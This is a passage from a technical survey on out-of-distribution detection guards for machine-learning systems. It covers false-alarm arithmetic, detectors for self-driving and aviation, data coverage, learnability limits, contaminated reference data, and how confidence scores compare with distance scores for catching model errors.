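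The false-alarm guarantee also no longer holds when normal inputs change. If engineers calibrate a camera guard in summer, ordinary snow may raise an alarm on every frame. Updating the guard while it runs is also risky, because an input stored by mistake affects the scores of later ones. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that the actual false-alarm rates of detectors that update this way could drift arbitrarily far from the nominal rate. When anomalies were rare and came in bursts, detectors that stored new examples without a strict check had an AUROC 0.163 lower than the same detectors without updates.

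### How many alarms are real

A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. A guard that checks ten inputs a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a 1% rate gives about 360 false alarms an hour, and the 5% rate common in benchmarks would give 1,800. Reducing this to one an hour requires a rate of 1/36,000, and a conformal p-value that small requires at least 35,999 calibration examples.

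When anomalies are rare, most alarms are false. If a share *π* of inputs is anomalous, the guard catches a share *d* of them, and its false-alarm rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are real is

*πd*/(*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, the guard catches 95% of anomalies, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. In a million inputs, the guard catches 95 of the 100 anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal inputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. Catching every anomaly would raise this to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real with the 95% catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

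Bates and colleagues show how to directly limit the share of alarms that are false when inputs come in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values in a batch, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *kq*/*m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values. On average over calibration sets and batches, at most a share *q* of the flagged inputs is normal. But if a batch of 10,000 contains one anomaly and *q* is 10%, flagging that anomaly alone requires a p-value of at most 0.00001, which requires at least 99,999 calibration examples. The procedure also needs the whole batch before it can flag anything, so it is better suited to reviewing the previous day's transactions than to checking inputs in a moving car.

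### Adding up evidence over time

A guard on a continuous stream can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious inputs in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three would reduce a rate of 1% to one in a million. But successive video frames look alike, so an unusual road sign may raise an alarm on every frame it appears in.

If the guard compares every input with the same calibration set, the p-values are correlated even when the inputs are independent, because an unrepresentative set shifts them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect on Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values. With large samples and three times as many new inputs as calibration examples, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

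*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020), from Vanderbilt University, presents two detectors for self-driving cars, both of which accumulate evidence. One uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution and can rebuild many slightly different versions of the image from it.

1. It rebuilds the current camera frame *N* times and measures each reconstruction error.
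2. It converts each error into a p-value by comparing it with the errors on calibration images.
3. It combines the *N* p-values into one number, *M* = ∫₀¹ (*εp*₁^(*ε*−1) × … × *εp*_N^(*ε*−1)) d*ε*, which is large when many of them are small.
4. It updates a running total, *S*_t = max(0, *S*_(t−1) + log *M*_t − *δ*), and raises an alarm when *S*_t exceeds a threshold *τ*.

In step 3, for example, if *ε* = ½, each p-value contributes a factor of 1/(2√*p*), which is 5 for *p* = 0.01 and about 0.7 for *p* = 0.5. The factors for ten p-values of 0.01 multiply to about 10 million, and those for ten p-values of 0.5 multiply to about 0.03. The integral averages over all values of *ε* between 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose one.

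The running total, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a brief oddity from raising an alarm. With *δ* = 6 and *τ* = 156, a single frame with log *M* = 20 adds 14 to the total, and three ordinary frames with log *M* near zero bring it back to zero. If log *M* stays at 20, the total passes *τ* on the twelfth frame and raises the alarm. But if log *M* never exceeds 6, the total stays at zero however long the change lasts. Hodge and colleagues want monitoring to cover both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot, but one setting of *δ* may not suit both.

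The other detector uses deep support vector data description. It computes one p-value per frame and combines those from the last *N* frames, without a running total.

If the p-values were independent and uniformly distributed, *M* would average 1 on normal inputs and would reach 100 at most 1% of the time. The 2020 paper argued that the rebuilt images met these conditions. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) corrected that claim, because the rebuilt images all depend on the same input and do not come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Frames in a sliding window are not independent either. The researchers therefore had to choose *δ* and *τ* by experiment. Their p-value also leaves out the added 1, so a frame stranger than every calibration image gets *p* = 0, which makes *M* infinite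 unless the software sets a minimum *p*.

### Emergency braking and self-driving

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on a simulated car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning used the estimate to brake. The researchers trained the network with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale up to 100. In 92 of the 200 test runs, the rain gradually rose above 20. The rain changed only the images, not the car's grip on the road. In one run, the distance error still reached almost 9 metres and the car crashed.

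The table gives some of the results. The delay runs from the moment the rain setting passed 20, and the camera took 20 frames a second.

| Detector | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Misses in 92 rainy runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 versions, *τ* = 42 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 s |
| Autoencoder, 10 versions, *τ* = 156 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 s |
| Data description, 10 frames, *τ* = 12 | 1 | 0 | 0.72 s |
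| Data description, 10 frames, *τ* = 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s |
| Data description, 20 frames, *τ* = 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s |

Accumulating evidence across frames greatly reduced false alarms. A typical run lasted 7 seconds, or 140 frames, so a guard with a 1% false-alarm rate on single frames would have raised about 150 false alarms over the 108 normal runs. However, those runs total only about 13 minutes of driving, so even a detector that raised no false alarms in them could have a true rate as high as 14 an hour. The researchers also searched for settings with short delays and few false alarms, apparently on the same 200 runs, so the detectors may do worse on new ones.

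The delay matters too, because a car at 95 km/h travels about 17 metres in 0.66 seconds, but the network's errors were still small when the rain had only just passed 20. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the parts of the image that most affected the network's output. This made the autoencoder less sensitive to a speed-limit sign that it rebuilt badly, but the average delay rose to as much as 1.2 seconds.

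The data-description detector took about 2.4 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 31 milliseconds with ten versions. With twenty, it took 65 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames. A nearest-neighbour search on the raw images took about two seconds.

In another simulation, the researchers painted black lines on the road to mislead a network that steered the car directly from camera images. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 attacks, 69 of which caused a crash.

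They also fitted the detectors to recordings from a real Ford car driving in cloudy weather on freeways and bridges, then tested them on 50 twenty-second clips from similar conditions and 50 from a sunny residential area. There were no false alarms and at most one miss, with average delays of 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. The two drives differed in both weather and surroundings, so this was a fairly easy test. New kinds of object can be harder to detect. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports an AUROC of about 0.85 for airport images when the training data contained aircraft and ground vehicles but no people.

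### Choosing a threshold without examples of the threat

The Vanderbilt researchers could tune their braking detectors on rainy runs because they knew that rain was the threat. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much knowing the threat helps. They built 24 guards by applying four scores to two networks on each of three image collections. The scores were a Mahalanobis distance, boxes around activations, and two measures of the classifier's confidence. The researchers tested each guard against nine threats: three sets of new categories, three distortions such as blur, and three kinds of adversarial attack, in which someone alters an image to cause an error. A guard was meant to reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, whether or not the image was familiar.

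For each of the 216 combinations, the researchers chose thresholds using four sets of data: familiar images alone, with examples of the threat, with examples of the other eight threats, and with examples of all nine. They then tested each threshold on separate images.

Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on both familiar images and the actual threat. Performance was consistently worse without examples of that threat. When the actual threat was unknown, tuning on familiar images alone worked better than adding the other eight threats. In one example, the variety of threats spread the scores so widely that the threshold was either too low or too high. The statistical tests indicate which approach tends to perform better, but they don't measure the size of the difference.

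The study also compared ways to pick the best threshold on a given set. One maximises the geometric mean,

√(share of wrong predictions rejected × share of correct predictions accepted).

The resulting thresholds did better on this measure than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. But the measure doesn't account for how rare errors are. A guard that rejects 90% of wrong predictions and accepts 70% of correct ones scores 0.79, while one that rejects 50% and accepts 95% scores 0.69. If nearly all predictions are correct, the first guard would raise about 10,800 false alarms an hour at ten inputs a second.

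More recently, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) created stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. They leave out some of the known categories, train a copy of the network on the rest, and treat the missing categories as unfamiliar. For CIFAR-10, they left out between one and five of the ten categories, with ten random choices for each number, and so trained 50 networks. They then chose the detector settings that, on average, best separated the left-out categories from the rest.

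Tuning on left-out categories helped most with detectors that have several settings. One detector with seven settings, trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on handwritten digits, had an AUROC of 0.79 after tuning on left-out categories and 0.52 after tuning on random noise. Results were mixed for detectors with a single setting. The method tunes the score rather than the alarm threshold, so engineers would still need a calibration set to control false alarms. They could also use the left-out categories to estimate a detection rate, but the estimate would apply only to threats that resemble those categories.

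## Which unusual inputs pass because they lie inside the bounds?

Bounds easily catch a value that is strange on its own, such as a person's height of 246 cm. They miss inputs in which every value is in range and something else is wrong. Foorthuis (2020), in *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies*, sorts anomalies into 63 subtypes, and many of them involve no extreme value at all. For an input guard, the main ways to escape are these:

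| Why the input passes | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combination of ordinary values | A person 182 cm tall who weighs 53 kg | A score that considers the values together |
| Empty region inside the bounds | A broken compass that outputs the middle of its range | A nearest-neighbour or density score |
| Ordinary readings in an abnormal order | A summer temperature in winter | A check that includes the date or earlier readings |
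| Corrupted value that lands in range | An altitude of 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 | A second, independent sensor |
| Relevant quantity that nobody measures | A take-off in unusually hot air | A new measurement |
| Anomaly already in the reference set | A fraud that the records list as a normal payment | A cleaner reference set |

### Combinations, gaps and order

A score such as the Mahalanobis distance can catch many rare combinations of numbers, as it did for the pump's blocked pipe. Categories can also form strange combinations. Foorthuis gives the example of a dog recorded as male, a puppy and pregnant. A guard can catch this record by counting how often each pair of categories occurs together in the reference set.

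Bounds, convex hulls and Mahalanobis distance can all miss an input that lies in an empty region within the reference data, so detecting it requires a different score. Suppose a system stores a compass heading as the sine and cosine of the angle, which avoids the jump from 359 degrees to 0. Every valid reading then lies on a circle of radius 1. If the compass fails and both numbers become zero, the reading is at the centre of the circle, inside the bounds of −1 and 1 and inside the convex hull. If the reference headings are spread evenly, the reading is also exactly at their average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, which is lower than that of any valid heading.

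A nearest-neighbour check would catch the fault, because the broken reading is at a distance of 1 from every reference example, while a valid reading is typically about 0.003 from the nearest of 1,000. Sahigara and colleagues note that tilted boxes, like ordinary boxes and hulls, cannot detect empty regions inside them. Foorthuis writes that isolation forests and one-class support vector machines are not designed to find points surrounded by normal data.

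A check that scores each reading separately cannot detect an abnormal order, because shuffling the readings would not change any score. Suppose a machine normally alternates between phases A and B but runs B twice in a row. Each reading is ordinary on its own, so both pass. If the check also receives the previous phase, it can score the two phases together and detect that the pair (B, B) is rare. Detecting longer patterns, such as a winter with many unusually warm days, may require testing a whole batch of readings.

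### A take-off with two hidden errors

Corrupted values and missing measurements are harder to deal with. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a model that an aircraft uses during take-off. Its inputs are altitude, with bounds of 0 and 15,000 feet, and Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound), with bounds of 0 and 0.4. The altitude range starts at 0 because there was too little take-off data from airports below sea level to train the model.

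An aircraft at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet is outside these bounds, so the guard should raise an alarm. But if a scaling error during data preparation turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, the guard accepts the input and the model gives an answer based on the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues call such an input an "inlier", a word statisticians more often use for a normal data point.

The altitude bound cannot catch this error, because dividing by ten brings every altitude from 0 to 150,000 feet into range, and no airliner flies nearly that high. A more sophisticated score would not help either, because Mach 0.35 at 2,000 feet is an ordinary reading during take-off. An aircraft that really was at 2,000 feet would produce the same two numbers, so any check that uses only those numbers must treat the two aircraft alike. Engineers could catch the error by also checking the altitude before the scaling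 step, if the original value is still available and correct.

The other error concerns air temperature. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, both values are within bounds, but the model gives the response suited to Mach 0.225. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed is a lower Mach number. The specification lists only altitude and speed, so it either ignores temperature or assumes that every flight takes place in conditions like those in the training data.

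The numbers are only illustrative. Temperature alone would lower Mach 0.3 to Mach 0.225 at that altitude only if the air were at about 190 °C. Air 20 °C warmer than standard would lower it to Mach 0.289.

Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" to mean an input that lies within all the listed ranges but that an additional parameter would have excluded. They argue that a monitor may be unable to detect a novelty in operation. If it could, engineers would already have put the relevant feature in the specification, and the input would no longer count as a novelty.

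This argument assumes that engineers list every feature they can detect, but they may leave out something a sensor already records because nobody realised it mattered. Airliners measure the outside air temperature, so a guard that compared all the aircraft's recorded quantities with a reference set could flag an unusually hot day even if the specification did not mention temperature. Similarly, the amount of edges in the image revealed the tape over the lens of DLR's drone. The argument is much stronger when no sensor records the missing quantity or anything related to it.

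An incomplete specification can also cause false alarms. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the system was meant to serve them too, the guard would reject inputs it should accept.

### Trying to close the gaps

Engineers can add a missing quantity to the specification. If air temperature were included, the guard could reject a take-off in hotter air than the training data contain. But someone first has to realise that temperature matters. According to Kaakai and colleagues, engineers discover such omissions during testing, while validating the domain, or by analysing data from aircraft already in service. Each added quantity also needs a working sensor and more reference data, and causes additional false alarms.

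Several small boxes can follow the data more closely than one large box. For example, the take-off bounds allow an aircraft to be stationary at 15,000 feet, although no airport has a runway that high. Engineers could divide the altitude range into 15 bands of 1,000 feet and set a separate speed range for each, which would exclude impossible combinations of low speed and high altitude.

However, smaller boxes contain fewer examples, so their ranges reject more normal inputs. If 1,000 reference take-offs were spread evenly over the 15 bands, each band would have about 67. Setting the speed range from the minimum and maximum in each band would reject about 3% of normal speeds, compared with 0.2% for a single range. The corrupted reading of Mach 0.35 at 2,000 feet would still pass, because it would fall in a box with many genuine take-offs.

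For corrupted values, Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking inputs from different kinds of sensors. If an altimeter that measures air pressure gives 2,000 feet and a satellite receiver gives 20,000, at least one is wrong. The check fails if both readings pass through the same faulty scaling step. It can also miss the error near the ground, where a true altitude of 300 feet becomes 30, because two working sensors might sometimes differ by 270 feet. On the hot day, cross-checking would not help, because both sensors would be correct.

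A monitor can also check the model's output. Kaakai and colleagues note that this sometimes catches the effects of a novel input, if the model's response is outside its permitted range. In their example, though, the response suits Mach 0.225, an ordinary take-off speed, so it would probably be within range. An output check is therefore useful against extreme errors but can easily miss a plausible wrong answer.

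### Proving that the data cover the domain

Engineers could also try to show that the bounds contain no untested regions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this and applies it to VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The method divides the range of each variable into bins and counts the combinations of bins that contain at least one example.

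| Variable | Bins |
|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 |
| The aircraft's own vertical speed | 32 |
| The other aircraft's vertical speed | 32 |
| Seconds until the closest approach | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 |

These five variables give 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers left out the previous advice and considered only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, which reduced the number to 192,000. They had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which fell into only 6,455 of these, or 3.36%. A box test with the same ranges would accept all 192,000 combinations, although more than 96% of them contain no data.

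They then removed combinations that could not lead to a near collision. With six seconds left, for example, an aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of at most 320 feet. The researchers count a separation below 100 feet as a near collision, so they can ignore altitude differences above 420 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart.

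This left 76,416 combinations, but the share with data fell to 2.62% because most of the combinations with data had been removed. The low share is unsurprising, since the earlier simulations were not designed to cover the domain. The method also lists the combinations that lack data, which engineers can use to generate new simulations.

Even full coverage would leave important gaps. A combination counts as covered if it has one example, whether or not the model handles it correctly, so the researchers describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Their simplified domain also leaves out encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Including that aircraft's 32 possible speed bins would raise the number of combinations from 192,000 to about 6.1 million.

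Coverage also cannot show that a parameter is missing. If speed and altitude are the only parameters, a data set with take-offs at every permitted combination of the two would reach 100% coverage even if all of them were recorded in cold air.

Coverage also doesn't show whether common situations are common in the data. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) therefore add a test of whether each parameter follows the distribution that engineers expect. The test treats one parameter at a time, so it can miss unusual combinations. Suppose two parameters each have ten equally likely bins, and the examples are spread evenly across the bins, but every example falls in the same-numbered bin for both parameters. Each parameter matches its expected distribution exactly, but only 10 of the 100 combinations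 contain data. Their full process also requires a check on combinations for this reason.

### When detection can be learned at all

Some of these difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power and a perfect description of normal inputs. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that, apart from degenerate cases, every test that examines one input at a time does no better than random guessing against some kinds of anomaly. Such a test reduces each input to one score, and anomalies can differ from normal inputs without changing the distribution of scores.

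Suppose normal inputs are rolls of a fair die, and the anomaly is a loaded die that always shows four. A fair die shows each number with probability 1/6, so a score based on that probability is the same for every roll and cannot separate the two dice. A guard that flagged every four would catch this loaded die but miss one that always showed five.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that no test can separate anomalies from normal inputs perfectly if the two overlap. The corrupted altitude is an example because it is identical to a genuine reading. An attacker who knows how a guard works can also craft inputs that pass it.

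Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied what a guard can learn from normal examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single method's error approaches the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows, for every distribution under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable in general when normal and anomalous inputs can overlap. They also found that, even without overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

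Choosing a different kind of model does not remove the problem. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that even when normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap, no method can guarantee an error rate below *α*(1 − *α*) in every such case, where *α* is the share of inputs that are anomalous. With 10% anomalies, this limit is 9%, while a guard that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%. This is because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many distributions, some of which have anomalies in the spaces between the examples.

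Detection becomes learnable with further assumptions. The table gives some of Garov and Chaudhuri's results, which all apply when normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap.

| Additional assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| There is a known minimum gap between normal and anomalous inputs | Yes |
| The density of normal or of anomalous inputs has a known limit on how sharply it changes | Yes |
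| Normal inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | Not in general with two or more quantities |
| Normal inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes, with a convex hull, but no fixed number of examples is always enough |

If the gap *τ* is known, the guard accepts an input when it is within *τ* of at least one reference example, which is a nearest-neighbour check with *k* = 1. It never accepts an anomaly, because every anomaly is more than *τ* from every reference example. Its false alarms become rarer as the reference set grows.

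If engineers also know a limit on the size of the normal region, they can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. That number may be enormous when each input has many quantities. Covering a cube whose sides are ten times the gap takes at least 32 examples for inputs with two quantities and at least 3.9 billion for inputs with ten.

The convex case can fail because normal inputs may lie mostly on the region's edge. Suppose nearly all of them lie on the rim of a disc. The hull of any finite set of examples touches the rim only at those examples, so almost every new normal input falls outside the hull and fails the check.

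These results help explain why detectors do well on some benchmarks. House numbers and photographs of animals differ greatly, so a suitable network's activations for the two may be far apart. Engineers who deploy a guard usually don't know whether a similar gap separates normal inputs from the anomalies they will meet, because they have no examples of those anomalies.

### When the reference set contains anomalies

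The learnability results also assume that every reference example is normal, which is often untrue. For example, fraud investigators can verify only a small share of transactions, and the rest are recorded as normal. Some benchmarks have the same problem. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that 122 of the 259 series in a Yahoo collection have anomalies in their training data.

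An anomaly in the reference set, like any corrupt record, can make similar inputs look normal. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) measured this effect on 47 data sets, giving each method either a clean reference set or one with the same share of anomalies as the full data set. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Method | Clean reference set | Contaminated reference set |
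|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| Isolation forest | 0.796 | 0.764 |
| ZEN, the researchers' method | 0.852 | 0.797 |

The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data is around an input with how crowded it is around the input's neighbours. This score and the nearest-neighbour score lost the most points when the reference data was contaminated. The isolation forest lost only about three, perhaps because each of its trees uses a small random sample that contains few anomalies. It did worse than the nearest-neighbour score with clean data but better with contaminated data, so engineers need some idea of how clean their reference set is before they choose a score.

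ZEN measures nearest-neighbour distances between the activations of a network that others had trained on artificial tables. To limit the damage from contamination, it gives each reference example a trust weight,

*w* = e^(−*λâ*),

where *â* measures how isolated the example is from the rest of the reference set and *λ* controls the strength of the correction. The guard divides each distance by the weight of the reference example. With *λ* = 1 and *â* = 2, the weight is about 0.14, so an input close to that example appears about seven times as far away.

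This weighting works best when the hidden anomalies are isolated. Similar frauds would keep high weights because they lie close to one another. The weighting could also reduce the weights of a harmless start-up phase that has only a few examples.

Contamination also harms guards that learn from sequences. *IMPACT* (2026) reports that existing methods for time series missed more anomalies as the researchers raised contamination from 2% to 10%. In *ContraLog* (2026), the performance of a detector for computer logs declined moderately with up to 2% contamination, but its F1 score fell to 62% at 5%.

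Hidden anomalies in the calibration set change the alarm threshold rather than the scores. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found that these anomalies usually make a guard raise too few alarms. They tend to have high scores, which push the threshold up, so false alarms become rarer and misses more common. If the anomalies scored lower than normal inputs, the false-alarm rate could rise above its guaranteed limit.

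Suppose a guard has 999 calibration examples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, so it raises an alarm when at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. Suppose also that every anomaly scores higher than every normal input. With a clean calibration set, the guard would catch every anomaly. But if 20 of the calibration examples (about 2%) are hidden anomalies, a new anomaly must rank among the top 10 of the 21 anomalies to raise an alarm, so the guard catches only 10/21 of new anomalies, or about 48%.

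Bashari and colleagues suggest that experts inspect a limited number of the highest-scoring examples, such as 50, and remove only the confirmed anomalies. In the contaminated set above, the experts would find all 20, and the guard would again catch every anomaly with a false-alarm rate just under 1%. Deleting the 20 highest scores without inspection would also work in this example, but it is risky. If all 999 examples were normal, it would lower the threshold and raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.9%. Expert inspection is less useful for an anomaly with an ordinary score, because the experts would never inspect it.

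## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong output?

Comparing an input with a reference set can show that it is unlike the training data. It cannot show whether the model will get the input wrong, which is usually what people who rely on the model need to know. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge guards by the errors they stop. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs that it gets right:

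*D*_f = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) is the correct one. Every other input is out-of-model-scope. If engineers train a second network on the same images, it will probably make different mistakes and so have a different scope, even though the same images are familiar to both networks.

A guard that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would therefore still go wrong in two ways:

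| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The guard accepts a correct answer | The guard accepts an error, which may be dangerous |
| Unfamiliar input | The guard rejects a correct answer, and the system loses service | The guard stops an error |

Engineers describe the lost service as reduced availability, meaning the system is less ready to do its job. An air taxi that turns away from an empty landing pad because of unusual light loses time and battery charge. Accepting a wrong output can be much worse. DLR's detector missed some mannequins even within its operating limits.

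If the unfamiliar inputs belong to categories that are new to the model, the model gets all of them wrong, so rejecting them never discards a correct answer. The guard can still accept familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Where unfamiliarity begins

Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps and measured how often a network classified them correctly.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
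|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

The photographs do not clearly become out-of-distribution (OOD) at any step. If engineers count photographs as OOD from a factor of 2 upward, a perfect OOD detector will reject four photographs that the network labels correctly for every one it mislabels at that factor. If they start at 4, the detector will accept every photograph at a factor of 3, where the network is wrong 45% of the time. The factor also does not determine whether the network labels an individual photograph correctly. The network recognised one cat even at a factor of 4, but labelled an unaltered frog as a ship.

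Engineers could instead call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition is clear, but it depends on the model and applies only to whole sets, so a guard cannot apply it to a single image. Whether the model's answer is correct is more definite than whether an image is OOD, and researchers can check it for any labelled test image. A guard in use has no labels, so it must still rely on indirect signs, such as distance from the reference set or the model's confidence.

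For mild changes, it may be better to improve the model than to reject the inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* notes that hospitals would often prefer a model that works on images from another hospital to one that only flags them. The two aims can conflict. When the researchers trained a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers, it got better at detecting most new categories, but its accuracy on familiar categories in altered images fell by more than 10%.

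### How many errors a perfect OOD detector stops

Guérin and colleagues paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones, which gave 27 datasets. Three of the nine sets contained new categories, three contained distorted images and three contained adversarial attacks. The researchers tested two types of network on each dataset, for 54 cases in all.

They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which used the true labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images came from new categories, it stopped less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case. It did worse with distortions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

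The brightness figures show how this happens. Suppose a system receives the 10,000 original test photographs and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. The perfect detector accepts all the originals, including the 630 that the network gets wrong.

| Unfamiliar images | Errors on them | Share of all errors stopped | Share of alarms that stop an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
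| Brightness factor 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |
| New categories | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |

These shares are high partly because half of the inputs are unfamiliar. If 100 inputs in 10,000 came from new categories, the network would make about 624 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on the unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector would then stop only 14% of the errors.

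The researchers also compared six real guards, and the ranking depended on whether they counted errors caught or unfamiliar images caught. The guard from *Outside the Box*, which draws boxes around activations, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images. ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before the network computes its output, also showed its clearest benefits when the researchers counted errors. An engineer who chooses a guard from a ranking of OOD detectors may therefore not get the one that stops the most errors.

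The difference also affects which examples belong in the reference set. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. These images are familiar because the network trained on them, but they don't represent what it handles well, and a few of them can make a box much larger. *Outside the Box* left such images out. Guérin and colleagues tested a simple version of that guard and found that leaving out these images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

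### Confidence and distance find different errors

The classifier's confidence often predicts errors on familiar inputs better than distance from the reference set does. Many of these errors occur near the boundary between two known categories. An image of a cat that looks like a dog may produce activations close to those of many reference images, so its anomaly score is low, but the network may give "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities.

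In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found that confidence separated wrong predictions from correct ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the distance to the average activations of the predicted class. Combining the distance with two measures of confidence gave 0.88, which was worse than confidence alone. This test used one network and a deliberately simple distance, but larger studies have reached similar conclusions. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that no published method they tested beat plain confidence across a realistic range of causes of failure. OOD methods did best only when the new categories were very different from the familiar ones.

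Some methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs make a model's errors harder to find. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) that popular OOD methods often lower the network's confidence in its correct answers, bringing it closer to the network's confidence in its wrong ones.

Rounding can also remove information from confidence scores. Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit arithmetic often rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, so the guard cannot rank those predictions. For one network on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

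A model's confidence can't replace a check of whether the input is familiar. A classifier can be undecided about a familiar photograph that shows several objects and confident about an unfamiliar striped texture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that confidence measures separated familiar photographs with several possible labels from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

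Confidence also becomes less reliable when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret images of the Earth's surface, using corrupted images to imitate such changes. On average across 15 models, 9.9% of test samples received a confident but wrong prediction. Sending low-confidence predictions to a person would not have caught these errors.

### Using both kinds of check

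One could reply to Guérin and colleagues that a system can check for both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each check its own score and threshold, and accept a prediction only if it passes both.

They report clear gains when the unfamiliar images are very different from the familiar ones. In one test on ImageNet, they averaged the error rate among accepted predictions over all levels of caution, counting every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. Adding a Mahalanobis distance to the network's confidence lowered this average from 9.8% to 7.7% for very different images, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% for similar ones. These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds, chosen in hindsight. That pair can never do worse than confidence alone, since the distance threshold could be set to accept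 everything.

In a fairer test, the researchers fixed the thresholds in advance, using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, and then tested them on handwritten digits. F1, which here treats every familiar input as one that the system should accept and classify correctly, was 0.244 with confidence alone, 0.249 with an OOD score alone and 0.260 with both. With the best thresholds for the digits, using both would have reached 0.319. Adding the confidence check to the OOD score therefore raised F1 by 0.011, but the poorly placed thresholds lowered it by about five times as much.

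A distance score is more useful alongside confidence if it measures something that confidence leaves out. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain that confidence reduces all the activations to one number. In a network with 768 activations, very small changes in 767 independent directions leave that number almost unchanged. An ordinary distance mostly measures how well the activations fit one category, which confidence already reflects. Their method therefore works as follows:

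1. It collects the activations of training images that the network classified correctly.
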